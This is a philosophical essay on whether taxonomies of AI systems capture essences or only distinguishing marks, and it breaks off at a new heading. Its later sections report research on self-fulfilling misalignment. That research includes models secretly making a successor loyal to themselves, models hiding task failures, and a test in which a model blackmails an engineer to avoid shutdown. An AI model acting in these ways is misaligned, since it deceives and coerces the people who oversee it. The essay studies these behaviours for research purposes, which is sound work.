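# Can taxonomies of AI systems define kinds by their essence, or only tell them apart?

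## Telling things apart and saying what they are

A taxonomy sorts things into named classes, usually with a definition for each class. Botanists have taxonomies of plants, and physicians have taxonomies of diseases. People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) now have many taxonomies, which cover AI agents, the ways AI systems go wrong, and the types of AI model. A definition in a taxonomy may help readers recognise the members of a class. It may also explain what makes them members, and so why they resemble one another in other respects. It is easy to mistake a definition that only helps readers recognise members for one that also explains. People disagree about whether taxonomies of AI systems ever explain their classes in this way, and the terms of that disagreement are much older than computers.

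### The featherless biped

Diogenes Laertius reports in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition) that Plato defined man as a two-footed, featherless animal, and his audience applauded. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a fowl, brought it into the lecture room and said that this was Plato's man. "Having broad nails" was then added to the definition.

The story may not be true. World History Encyclopedia's *The Life of Diogenes of Sinope in Diogenes Laertius* dates Diogenes Laertius, who tells it, to the third century CE, more than five hundred years after Plato. But the formula is early. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, gives "mortal, footed, biped, featherless animal" as a typical answer to the question of what man is, in Bouchier's translation of the *Posterior Analytics* (other translators have "wingless").

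What exactly did the chicken refute? For picking out the people in an Athenian street, the formula is fine. Everyone there has two feet and no feathers, give or take an amputee, and every other animal has feathers or the wrong number of feet. The trouble appears when the claim is written out in full. Let U be a domain of things, K a class within it and D some feature. Then D is a *distinguishing mark* of K in U if and only if:

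for every x in U, x is K if and only if x has D.

For D to be a mark of K in a domain U, everything in K must have D and nothing else in U may have it. If U grows, D remains a mark only if each new member has D if it is in K and lacks D if it is not. If "featherless biped" is the mark of human beings, adding a single plucked fowl to U makes the mark fail, even though human beings have not changed. Shrinking U cannot make a mark fail, because a mark in U is also a mark in every part of U. Someone who finds a mark by sorting the things at hand therefore needs a further reason to trust it elsewhere.

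Adding "broad nails" makes the formula fit fewer things, so it can exclude the plucked fowl, but it cannot include anyone the formula wrongly leaves out, such as a man who has lost a leg. A shaved ape that had learned to walk upright would require yet another clause. We could keep adding clauses for a long time and learn very little about what a human being is. Diogenes removed a feature by which people tell birds from men, but plucking the fowl did not change what kind of animal it was.

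### Property and definition

In the *Topics*, his handbook of argument, Aristotle distinguishes four things that can be said of a subject. A *definition* is a phrase that states the thing's essence, or what it is. A *genus* is the wider kind to which the thing belongs. If asked what an ox is, one may answer "an animal", but the same answer fits other kinds of thing. An *accident* is something that may or may not belong to the thing, such as sitting. A *property*, in a much narrower sense than the modern one, belongs to every instance of the thing and to nothing else, but does not indicate its essence.

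Aristotle's example of a property is the ability to learn grammar. If something is a man, he holds, it can learn grammar, and if it can learn grammar, it is a man. That satisfies the formula above. But the ability is something that human beings have because of what they are, and it calls for an explanation from some other fact about them. (Whether it still satisfies the formula is a nice question. A computer program that has picked up grammar from examples is arguably the plucked fowl of this case.)

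He also saw that distinguishing marks depend on the domain. "Two-footed" is a property of man relative to a horse and a dog, and sitting is a temporary property of a man while he is the only one in the room sitting. He uses "property" without qualification only for what could not belong to anything else. The definition of a distinguishing mark used here is less strict and includes the relative and temporary cases.

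A definition must at least be a mark that tells the thing defined apart from other things. Aristotle points out that one can refute a proposed definition by showing that it also fits something else, as the Cynic did. But showing that the phrase and the name apply to the same things is not enough to establish a definition, so no number of correctly sorted cases can prove one.

### A definition that states the cause

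Aristotle argues in *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific knowledge, that a definition must also state a cause. He uses the planets as an example. Suppose that heavenly bodies that do not twinkle are near, and that near ones do not twinkle. We can then validly prove that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, or that they do not twinkle from the fact that they are near. Only the second proof explains its conclusion, because the planets do not twinkle because of their nearness. Not twinkling is still a good mark of nearness, and people use it because it is easier to observe.

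Aristotle's main example is the eclipse of the moon. An eclipse is the moon's loss of light when the earth screens it from the sun, so the definition also explains why the moon goes dark. For Aristotle, knowing what a thing is and knowing why it is are the same.

He also describes the stage before anyone has that answer. An observer notices that the moon is full but casts no shadows, though nothing visible stands in the way. The observer knows that there is an eclipse and has a reliable sign of one. But the earth might be screening the moon, the moon might be turning round, or its light might be going out. These explanations fit the sign equally well but differ on nearly everything else, including when the next eclipse will come, so an observer who has only the sign can infer little more.

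Thunder is another example. Aristotle allows that one may define it as noise in the clouds, or as the noise of fire being quenched in the clouds, which includes the cause. Philosophers call a definition that states a kind's essence a *real definition*, as opposed to one that only fixes how a word is used. Definitions that only fix a word's use are easy to give. Aristotle remarks that one can know what "goat-stag" means even though there are no goat-stags whose nature one could know.

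Fire quenched in a cloud does not cause thunder. Aristotle used that account only as an illustration, and in *Meteorology* he explains thunder by moist and dry exhalations instead. Modern physics rejects both explanations and attributes thunder to air that lightning heats and expands. "Noise in the clouds" still mostly works as a description of thunder. A definition that states a cause may be wrong about that cause, a risk that a mere mark avoids, which is a good reason to prefer marks while the causes are unknown.

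### What division leaves out

Most taxonomies, ancient or modern, work by division. The classifier splits a wide class by some feature, splits the parts again, and forms a definition from the features along each branch. "Featherless biped" looks like a definition made this way. Aristotle thought that division could not establish what a thing's essence is, and he had two sets of reasons.

Aristotle's logical objection is that division assumes what it appears to prove. The divider asks whether man is animal or inanimate and is told "animal", then asks whether he lives on land or in water, and so on. The earlier steps don't force the answer at any fork. The finished formula might be wholly true of man and still not show what man is. It might include something inessential or leave out something that matters. If someone asks "why?" about any item in it, the divider can only reply that the branches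 came out that way. Aristotle still thinks division has some worth, since it gives knowledge "in another way", as induction does, and sets out in order what has already been granted.

Aristotle's other complaints about two-way division come from his biology. In *On the Parts of Animals*, he first objects that it breaks up groups that belong together. The published schemes of his day put some birds with the water animals and other birds elsewhere. Dividing animals into wild and tame does similar damage, because horses, dogs, pigs and goats can be either, and taming a horse doesn't make it a different species. Dividing them into flyers and walkers separates some ants from others. Negative terms are also bad places to divide, since there are kinds of feather but no kinds of featherlessness. This is a problem for defining humans as featherless bipeds. And if a classifier first separates feathered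 animals from featherless ones and then divides the feathered into wild and tame, the second division has nothing to do with the first, so the resulting definition only joins unrelated features with "and".

One of his arguments does not work as it stands. He says repeated two-way splitting would make the number of species four or some other power of two, which is plainly false of animals. But that follows only if every branch splits to the same depth, and a classifier doesn't have to split them that way.

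His positive advice is to start from groups that people already recognise, such as birds and fishes, and to define each by many features at once. This fits badly with the hope of finding a single difference that marks out each kind, and it anticipates views on which a kind is a bundle of traits. Starting from familiar groups can also mislead. People recognise reptiles as readily as birds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) reports that biologists now believe reptiles do not form a natural kind.

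A mark that tells a kind apart in one domain might fail in a wider one, but even a mark that could not possibly fail may not be an essence. Many twentieth-century philosophers held that a feature is essential to an individual thing if the thing could not exist without it. The philosopher Kit Fine's paper "Essence and Modality" (1994) is the standard case against this view.

On the usual view of sets, Socrates cannot exist without belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates. If essential features are just those that a thing cannot lack, then belonging to this set is essential to Socrates. Fine finds this incredible, because one could know everything about what Socrates is without ever having heard of sets. Although neither Socrates nor the set can exist without the other, only the set's essence involves the other, because nobody can say which set it is without mentioning Socrates. Socrates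 also could not have failed to be distinct from the Eiffel Tower, but the tower has no place in an account of what he is. *Essence and Modality: Continued Debate* counts five objections of this type in Fine's paper and gives his diagnosis that an essential feature has to answer the question "What is it?", which a great many unavoidable features do not.

Most philosophers who write on essence accept Fine's counterexamples, though they still disagree about what should replace the account he attacked. His cases concern individuals, but Aristotle had already given one for classes. All triangles, and no other straight-sided plane figures, have angles that add up to two right angles, so adding more such figures to the domain will never produce an exception. Yet Aristotle does not let a classifier divide figures on this basis, because the sum of the angles is an attribute of the triangle and not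 part of its essence. A mark can therefore fail either by breaking down in a larger domain or by holding everywhere without explaining anything.

### Three grades of class

All this leaves three grades of class, which differ in what a person may infer from knowing that something is a member.

The lowest grade of class has only a *distinguishing mark*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of "footwear under $100", a grouping that reflects somebody's budget. One can tell from a shoe's price whether it belongs, but knowing that it belongs tells one only that it costs less than $100. A buyer who examined fifty such shoes would learn almost nothing about the material of the fifty-first.

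A *causal kind* is a class whose traits occur together because of a common cause or mechanism, even if no trait is present in every member. Sunflowers, for example, tend to have a tall stem, rough leaves and a large yellow head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this clustering to their belonging to one species, probably united by shared ancestry or interbreeding. A gardener who has grown a few can expect the next one to need plenty of sun and moist, well-drained soil. Philosophers call a category *projectible* when people can expect what they learn from some members to hold for others they have not examined. The expectation may fail for an occasional plant, and it is no longer justified where the common cause stops operating.

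An *essence* is what makes a thing the kind of thing it is and explains the other traits typical of the kind. Gold is the standard example. Its atomic structure belongs to every sample and to nothing else, and explains its colour and malleability. Anyone who knows that a lump is gold can infer that it will dissolve in mercury at room temperature and resist most acids, even if it comes from a mine that nobody has opened yet. But an essence supports such inferences only about the traits it explains. Diamond and graphite are both carbon, so knowing that something is carbon is not enough to tell whether it will cut glass.

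People can mistake two kinds for one, as they did with jade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the name covers two distinct minerals. Someone who studied samples of one mineral and applied the results to all jade would sometimes be wrong, and couldn't tell from the name.

The grades do not nest neatly. An essence that all and only the members of a class have also distinguishes them, but a causal kind may have no visible mark, since any given trait may be missing from some of its members. Grading a definition also differs from grading the class it defines. "Noise in the clouds" states only a mark, but the noise it picks out has a cause. Likewise, a taxonomy may state only marks even if some of its classes have essences that nobody has found. The claim that there is nothing to explain is therefore much stronger than the complaint that a definition explains nothing, and it needs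 its own argument.

Each grade has its defenders. John Locke doubted that science could get beyond the observable features people attach to a name. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam brought essences back into favour in the 1970s. Accounts of kinds as groups of traits that reliably occur together descend from John Stuart Mill and, more recently, Richard Boyd. All of them were mainly concerned with natural things, but the fact that AI systems are artificial does not immediately rule them out, because the word "natural" in "natural kind" describes the grouping rather than its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts elements synthesised in a laboratory among the candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, and treats it as an open question whether a chemical kind can be natural if every instance of it is artificial.

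### AI models and the taxonomies that sort them

An AI *model* is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The output depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*, of which the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. *Training* sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training ends. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes between input and output, and they change with each input. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on far fewer examples, to change its behaviour. An AI *system* is a model together with the software around it, such as the tools it can operate or the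 instructions it receives before a user types anything.

Engineers can therefore know the full training procedure and print out every weight, and still be unable to say why a model gave a certain answer. They have to find the *mechanism*, meaning the parts and operations inside the system that produce the behaviour. Until they do, a person who sorts models by their behaviour is in much the same position as the observer who sees that the full moon casts no shadows.

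Three sorts of taxonomy are at issue, and a specimen of each will give the flavour.

Taxonomies of agents sort systems that select actions in pursuit of a goal. One textbook entry is the *simple reflex agent*, which has no memory and chooses each action from its present input alone. The entry gives a rule for telling such agents from those with a memory. A thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the room is too cold and a chess program that looks only at the current position both satisfy this rule, but they seem to have little else in common.

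Taxonomies of failure modes name recurring ways in which AI systems go wrong. The best known is *hallucination*, in which the system produces a fluent statement that is false or that its sources don't support. This definition describes only the output. It doesn't specify what happened in the weights and activations to produce it, so two hallucinations may have different internal causes.

Taxonomies of model types group trained models by their architecture (the arrangement of the computation), by their training or by their descent from earlier models. One type defined by architecture is the *mixture-of-experts model*, in which some layers contain many sub-networks and a small component, the router, sends each piece of the input to only a few of them. This definition refers to the model's internal structure, and that structure explains at least one other trait. Because the model uses only a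 fraction of its weights on each piece of text, it needs less computation than a model of the same size that uses them all. It is much less clear whether the router also explains anything about how such models reason or fail.

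## The view that AI taxonomies only distinguish

One can extend the doubt about the router to AI taxonomies in general. On this view, a class such as "mixture-of-experts model" or "hallucination" collects whatever fits a description, and no further fact explains why its members belong together. The view has a weak and a strong form, matching two positions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes in the debate about science. A *weak conventionalist* holds that the classes people use are unlikely to match real divisions among things, chiefly because science is badly placed to discover such divisions. A *strong conventionalist* denies that such divisions exist. An argument that supports only the weak view cannot show that AI taxonomies can only tell kinds apart by their marks.

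### The clock at Strasbourg

John Locke supplied the classic argument for the weak view. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he distinguishes two things people call the essence of a sort. The *nominal essence* is the set of features we have chosen to go with a name. For gold, it is being a yellow body of a certain weight that is malleable and melts without boiling away in the fire. The *real essence* is the constitution of the body's tiny parts. Those features all depend on it, as do others the definition omits, such as gold's solubility in aqua regia, a mixture of acids.

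Locke says we sort things by their nominal essences, not their real ones, "because we know them not". He compares us to a countryman looking at the clock at Strasbourg, who sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the springs and wheels. Chemists found that different parcels of sulphur, or of antimony, behaved differently even though they were bought under the same name. If names followed real essences, that would be as impossible as two circles having different properties.

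People also disagree about where a sort ends. Locke notes that some define man as a rational animal and others as a featherless biped with broad nails. He tells of an abbot who was so misshapen at birth that those present debated whether to baptise him, then provisionally declared him a man. Locke thinks nobody would have needed to deliberate if nature had drawn the boundary. He still holds that experience limits how people define sorts. Nobody joins the voice of a sheep to the shape of a horse, because people build their ideas of sorts from qualities they have seen together.

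The chemists' complaint applies easily enough to AI classes such as hallucination, but the premise about ignorance is harder to apply. Nobody in 1690 could inspect the small parts of gold. An engineer can inspect a model's weights, change a few and run it again to see what happens, even if she cannot say what most of them do.

Locke expected artificial things to be easier to sort into kinds than natural ones. According to a summary on Brewminate, a history website, he argues later in the chapter that we devised these things ourselves and so already have a conception of their structure and operations. This is true of an AI model's architecture. Engineers design it, so they know what a router is for, as a clockmaker knows what a spring is for. But nobody designs the weights, so researchers have to investigate them much as the chemists investigated antimony.

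AI researchers have better instruments than the chemists had. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) concerns *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. Pushing the activations along such a direction can make the model show more of the trait. Vectors that the researchers extracted early in training still steered the finished model, although each later stage changed how the traits showed. This is modest knowledge of a model's inner constitution, and it does not establish that models with a given trait form a kind. But "we know them not" is no longer true without exception, and it may become less true every year.

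Locke also argues that our names would not follow the real essences even if someone discovered them, because ordinary people made languages long before there were sciences. This fits "agent" and "hallucination", which AI researchers borrowed from everyday speech, but not "mixture-of-experts", a name that engineers took from the mechanism. Scientists also sometimes give up the names they inherit. Chemists once recognised a kind called phlogisticated air, but they dropped it after Lavoisier.

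Locke's best argument applies even to someone who knows exactly how a thing works inside. He gives the example of watches. Some have four wheels and others five, and some have a balance regulated by a spiral spring while others do not. The watchmaker knows all of this, but it doesn't tell him which differences should count, so he still can't say whether the watches belong to one species or several. An engineer who perfectly understood every weight in an AI model would face the same question, because any two models differ somewhere inside.

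The reply is that a watchmaker who knows the parts can tell which differences cause others. If watches with a spiral spring keep better time, run longer and fail differently from other watches, then the spring explains a good deal, while the fifth wheel may explain almost nothing. He can rank the internal differences by how much follows from them, but only after deciding which consequences he cares about.

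### Six systems and three sorters

Florists call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", but botanists do not place them in the genus *Lilium*. The philosopher John Dupré argues from such cases that there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world, which cut across one another and serve different interests. He calls this view *promiscuous realism*.

Ingo Brigandt goes further in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'* and argues that aims help settle what a kind is. They determine which of the many real divisions are worth naming, and they set the standard for judging one account of a kind's boundaries better than another. He includes ethical and political aims as well as scientific ones, and counts the values of people who receive a psychiatric diagnosis. Several aims may bear on one kind and conflict, with one favouring a wide boundary and another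 a narrow one.

For example, suppose three people need to sort the same six AI systems. A regulator wants to know which systems' developers owe extra duties. A safety tester gives each system a task that the system cannot complete and checks whether it hides the failure. An engineer has to choose hardware for them and asks whether each is a mixture-of-experts model or a *dense* one, which uses all its weights on every piece of text.

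| System | Operations used in training | Hides its failure | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁵ | yes | dense |
| B | 2 × 10²⁵ | no | mixture-of-experts |
| C | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | no | dense |
| D | 9 × 10²⁴ | yes | mixture-of-experts |
| E | 3 × 10²⁴ | yes | dense |
| F | 1 × 10²³ | no | mixture-of-experts |

The regulator, drawing the line at 10²⁵ operations, groups A, B and C together. The tester groups A, D and E, and the engineer groups B, D and F. Each class overlaps the other two, but none contains another. Some philosophers require natural kinds to form a hierarchy, in which two kinds that overlap must be identical or one must contain the other. By that standard, at most one of these three classifications could be natural, and nothing about the six systems obviously determines which.

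The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers must, among other things, test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. A model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). By a common rule of thumb, training a dense model takes about six operations per weight per *token* (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it above. Nobody supposes that the extra two trillion tokens make the model a different kind of thing. The threshold is useful because a company can work out in advance which side of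 it a model will fall on.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, depends even less on what the systems are. Its decision tree sorts harms by who is accountable for them, based on whether one group of creators or many was responsible, whether they expected a large effect, and whether they foresaw or intended the harm. The six resulting classes are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, weaponisation by criminals, and weaponisation by states. Suppose a company releases a model that damages its users' health. The harm is "worse than expected" if the company was mistaken about the model, but falls under "wilful indifference" if the company knew of the danger and sold it anyway, even though the weights could be identical in both cases. The tree still gives every harm a place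 and points towards different remedies for negligence and for crime. Critch and Russell present it as one of many possible exhaustive taxonomies, and claim only that it is useful.

Some AI taxonomies succeed without identifying what makes a system the kind of system it is, but it doesn't follow that all of them are like this. A jeweller can sort six rings by metal, by size and by owner. These classifications cut across one another, as the regulator's, the tester's and the engineer's do, and people have good reasons for each. But only the classification by metal helps predict what aqua regia will do to a ring, and the existence of the other two doesn't change that.

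There are 31 ways to split six systems into two groups. A person's purpose may explain why they prefer one split, but it cannot make that split a good guide to a seventh system. The only way to find out whether it is a good guide is to test it. If the engineer finds that B and D do far less computation per word than their size would suggest, she can expect the same of F, because the router is responsible in each case. If the tester finds that A and D also falsify their records in a second test, it is much less clear whether E will too. That depends on whether all three hid their failures because of the same internal cause, which the first test did not show.

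Even the regulator's class is not purely a convention, because it depends on a causal claim. The law treats the number of operations used in training as a sign of capability, much as Aristotle's example treats not twinkling as a sign that a planet is near. A provider may dispute that sign in a particular case, and the European Commission may revise it. The sign is good only as long as more computation in training tends to produce more capable models. If developers learned to get the same capabilities from a hundredth of the computation, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would still be easy to apply, but the people who set it would want to move it because they are interested in capability.

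Neither philosopher behind this argument concludes that taxonomies only distinguish. Dupré insists that he is a realist. He holds that the overlapping kinds all really exist and that their members share properties. Brigandt points out that some scientific kinds have to support causal explanations, and that an account of such a kind must include the causal relations. People can choose whether to aim at explanation, but that choice does not let them decide which classes will serve the aim.

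In 2007, the philosopher Ian Hacking concluded from the number of rival theories of natural kinds that there is no such thing as a natural kind. Slater, in *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, thinks this inference is weak, because early students of electricity also disagreed about its nature, yet electricity existed. He proposes that a theory of natural kinds should attempt less. It might illuminate many of the non-arbitrary classifications in science without accounting for everything that makes a classification good. A similarly limited aim would suit AI taxonomies. Some could explain their classes, while others could serve purposes that don't require explaining them.

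### Whales, fish and mountains

Two essays that circulated widely among people interested in AI put this disagreement in a more popular form. In "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a biologist telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon can accept everything the biologist says about lungs and hair and still call whales fish. He uses the word for whatever swims in the sea, because the officials who manage ships and nets deal with whales and herring alike. Alexander concludes that a category boundary is like a border between countries, in that people can draw it well or badly for their purposes but it cannot be false. He wrote the essay to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with, on the ground that doing so helps them and burdens others little.

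Zack Davis replied in "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" (2019) that we categorize things to infer features we haven't observed from features we have. He argues that some boundaries support such inferences better than others, and that which ones do is a matter of fact once we have said what we want to predict. In his example, a political map leaves out mountains because it is about something else. But a map of mountains is worse if the mapmaker leaves off Mount Everest because his sister died climbing it and seeing the name makes him sad, even though he has a purpose in omitting it.

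Alexander and Davis are closer than their exchange suggests. Alexander doesn't deny that the biologist's category predicts more about a whale's anatomy, and Davis doesn't deny that a fisheries minister may care about something other than anatomy. They disagree about whether reasons unrelated to prediction, such as kindness or convenience, are ever good reasons for moving a boundary. Brigandt is nearer to Alexander on this point because he allows ethical and political aims.

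The legal threshold in AI mostly serves to separate companies that have a duty from those that don't, so it isn't a defect that the threshold leaves out natural differences between systems. Davis's objection would apply if a company called a certain kind of failure "creative variation" to keep it out of a safety report. The company's purpose would be clear, but anyone who relied on the report to predict what the model will do would be worse off. This argument gives grounds for preferring some classifications to others, but not for thinking that the best of them state essences. A boundary may support good predictions because of an underlying essence, a looser common cause, or reasons nobody knows.

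### Classes that change once people name them

The last and most radical argument, from Hacking's "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds" (1995), is that some classes are partly the product of our classifying. People, unlike gold, can change in response to what we call them. When doctors introduce a diagnosis, patients learn of it and may come to behave as people with that diagnosis are expected to. The doctors then find that the typical case has changed, and revise the description. Hacking's main example was multiple personality, a rare diagnosis that became common in North America in the 1970s and 1980s, while patients reported more and more separate personalities. If a class changes whenever someone describes it, it is hard to see what a real definition of it could define.

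Something similar can happen to an AI model even if it is not aware of anything. A developer first *pretrains* a language model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then *post-trains* it on a smaller body of examples to make it a useful assistant. The pretraining text includes much about AI, from research papers to science fiction. In much of the fiction, the machine lies to its makers or refuses to let them turn it off. If a developer then tells the finished model that it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the machines in those stories. A model that acts against its developers' intentions is *misaligned*, and researchers call this effect *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

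In 2026 several groups tested whether this happens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most material about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text. For the remaining two, they added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, to the ordinary text. In these documents, AI systems faced difficult choices and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned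 answer. The added documents covered situations similar to those in the first set of questions only.

| What the model had read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The result in the bottom row is striking, and it holds for questions on which the model had no special preparation. The result in the third row is much weaker. A model that guessed between the two answers would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could as easily reflect guessing as villainy, and there was no rise on the second set of questions. The second row matters most for a looping effect, since it concerns text that people had actually written. But Tice and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has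 read almost nothing about AI may also fail to understand what is at stake in the questions.

Post-training weakened the differences between the models but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and a prompt that asked for good behaviour. The model with the favourable documents then chose badly 9% of the time, and the one with ordinary text 34%. Oddly, the model that had read the extra bad examples now did better than the one that had not, which is not what we would expect from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Perhaps a model with a clear representation of misbehaviour is easier to train out of it.

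Answering questions about a situation is also different from acting in one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a case in which standard post-training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not when carrying out tasks. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini, on the documents of Tice and colleagues during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. On the two-answer questions, the resulting models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On realistic conversations, models trained on documents about good AI and models trained on documents about bad AI mostly scored alike. On tasks that required action, neither group differed significantly from a model trained without the extra documents.

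Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had more success with different texts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and behave. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement survived further training. The two companies used different documents, models and post-training, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explains the difference in results.

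Kutasov and colleagues also report an effect very close to what Hacking had in mind. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the weights were the same and only the name had changed. They suspect that under another name the model falls back on what it learned about AI in general, most likely from science fiction, though this remains a hypothesis. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a related worry from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He notes that text about superhuman AI is much darker than text about assistants, and worries that the problem may get worse when models begin to place themselves in the superhuman category.

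In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a small fictional world to test how deep the effect of such text goes. Their model assigns ships to trade routes, and may either follow a charter of rules or pick whatever is most profitable. They trained a model of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of text describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit recommended the same ship, so the examples favoured neither motive. When the two later recommended different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

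Descriptions of rules were also less effective than examples. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven rules and tested whether they followed the other two, which had appeared only in midtraining. Compliance rose from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of those two rules in the midtraining text with plain descriptions, much of the gain disappeared.

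A classification can change AI systems through design as well as through text. With the constitution, for example, a company writes down what Claude should be like and trains the model until it fits that description. Vaguer categories may have the same effect. If engineers think of an agent as something that pursues one goal without pause, they may build systems like that, even though people dispute whether "agent" names a single kind.

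None of these experiments tests the second half of a full loop, in which the altered members lead people to change the description. Researchers do allow for it, however. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail test, because a later model might have read about the test and how earlier models behaved in it.

### Feedback and real kinds

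Even if the loop is real and works in AI as Hacking thought it works in psychiatry, it would not follow that the classes involved are mere conventions. Rachel Cooper, in "Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds" (2004), argues that a human kind can be a natural kind even if classifying its members changes them. Members of natural kinds also change, sometimes because of what people do to them, and she argues that Hacking has not shown that change through ideas is relevantly different. Muhammad Ali Khalidi argues in "Interactive Kinds" (2010) that such feedback is not limited to human beings. Dog breeders, for example, select puppies according to their idea of a breed until the dogs match it, though the dogs know nothing about that standard.

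A fact can depend on what people think in two ways. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money. A bank run may begin because depositors believe it will, but here the belief is a *cause*, and the vaults it empties are empty whatever anyone thinks. The effects in the AI experiments are of this second kind. Text about well-behaved AI changed the model's weights, and the changed weights led it to choose differently. Merely deciding to call the model well-behaved would not have had the same result.

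Feedback does threaten projectibility over time. A psychiatrist who studied patients in 1960 could not safely apply the results to patients in 1985, and a researcher who studies today's assistants has a similar problem if later assistants are trained on the study. But feedback can also make the members of a class more alike. If many developers train on the same web text, and that text makes models classed as "AI assistants" more likely to behave in certain ways, then the text is a common cause of traits those models share. The models would then form a causal kind, though one that people partly created. Their common cause would explain their shared traits, and the view that taxonomies only distinguish denies that such an explanation exists.

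The members of such a kind may not have much else in common. In the dispatch experiment, 164 examples undid most of the effect of training on 190 million tokens. If real assistants are similar, two models trained on the same text may behave quite differently after a little fine-tuning, and testing one would be weak evidence about the other.

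## The view that some AI kinds have essences

A jeweller who tests one lump of gold learns something about every other lump, including those that someone has since melted or hammered flat. Philosophers who believe in essences explain this by what gold is. A tester of AI assistants cannot count on learning about every other assistant by testing one. But if some kind of AI system also has an essence, testing one system of that kind should reveal something about all the others, even those that someone has since modified.

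### Gold, water and their twins

In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke thinks that if the yellow look of gold turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that they had been wrong about its colour, not that there was no gold. He also thinks that a metal that looked just like gold would not be gold if its atoms lacked the 79 protons that gold atoms have. Locke thought the name "gold" applied to whatever had the features people attached to the name, but Kripke thinks it applies only to metal with gold's inner structure, even when the speakers have never heard of protons.

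Hilary Putnam argued similarly about water in 1975. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in everything people can readily observe, but where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is made of XYZ, his label for molecules quite different from H₂O. Intuitively, that liquid is not water, even though it quenches thirst.

Many of these arguments establish only a *partial essence*, a condition that every member of a kind must meet but that other things may meet too. For example, Kripke holds that tigers must be mammals, but so are many other animals. The philosopher Nathan Salmon found a deeper problem. One version of the water argument starts from a sample that is H₂O, adds the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure, and concludes that all water must be H₂O. But that premise is already a claim about what makes something the kind of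 substance it is, so the argument assumes an essence to prove one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke and Putnam ultimately appeal directly to intuition.

That is a serious limitation when classifying AI systems, because most people have a firm intuition that fool's gold is not gold, but hardly anyone has one about whether two chat assistants that give the same answers but have different architectures belong to one kind.

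Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, rely on causes instead. They accept that the kinds scientists study are complicated, but argue that a few core properties typically unify each one. A *super-explanatory* property is a single property that causes a great many of the traits a kind's members share, as the structure of the gold atom does for gold. On this view, such a property is the kind's essence because it explains why the other traits occur together. This helps anyone sorting AI systems, because people can investigate whether one property causes many others even if they have no intuitions about the case.

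One may doubt the last step, because even if a property causes all the others, it doesn't follow that nothing could belong to the kind without it. Someone could accept all the chemistry and still reject Kripke's verdict on the false gold. But a taxonomist of AI systems could leave this question open, since a property that explains many others supports predictions about unexamined members whether or not it is essential to the kind.

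### An algorithm with a real definition

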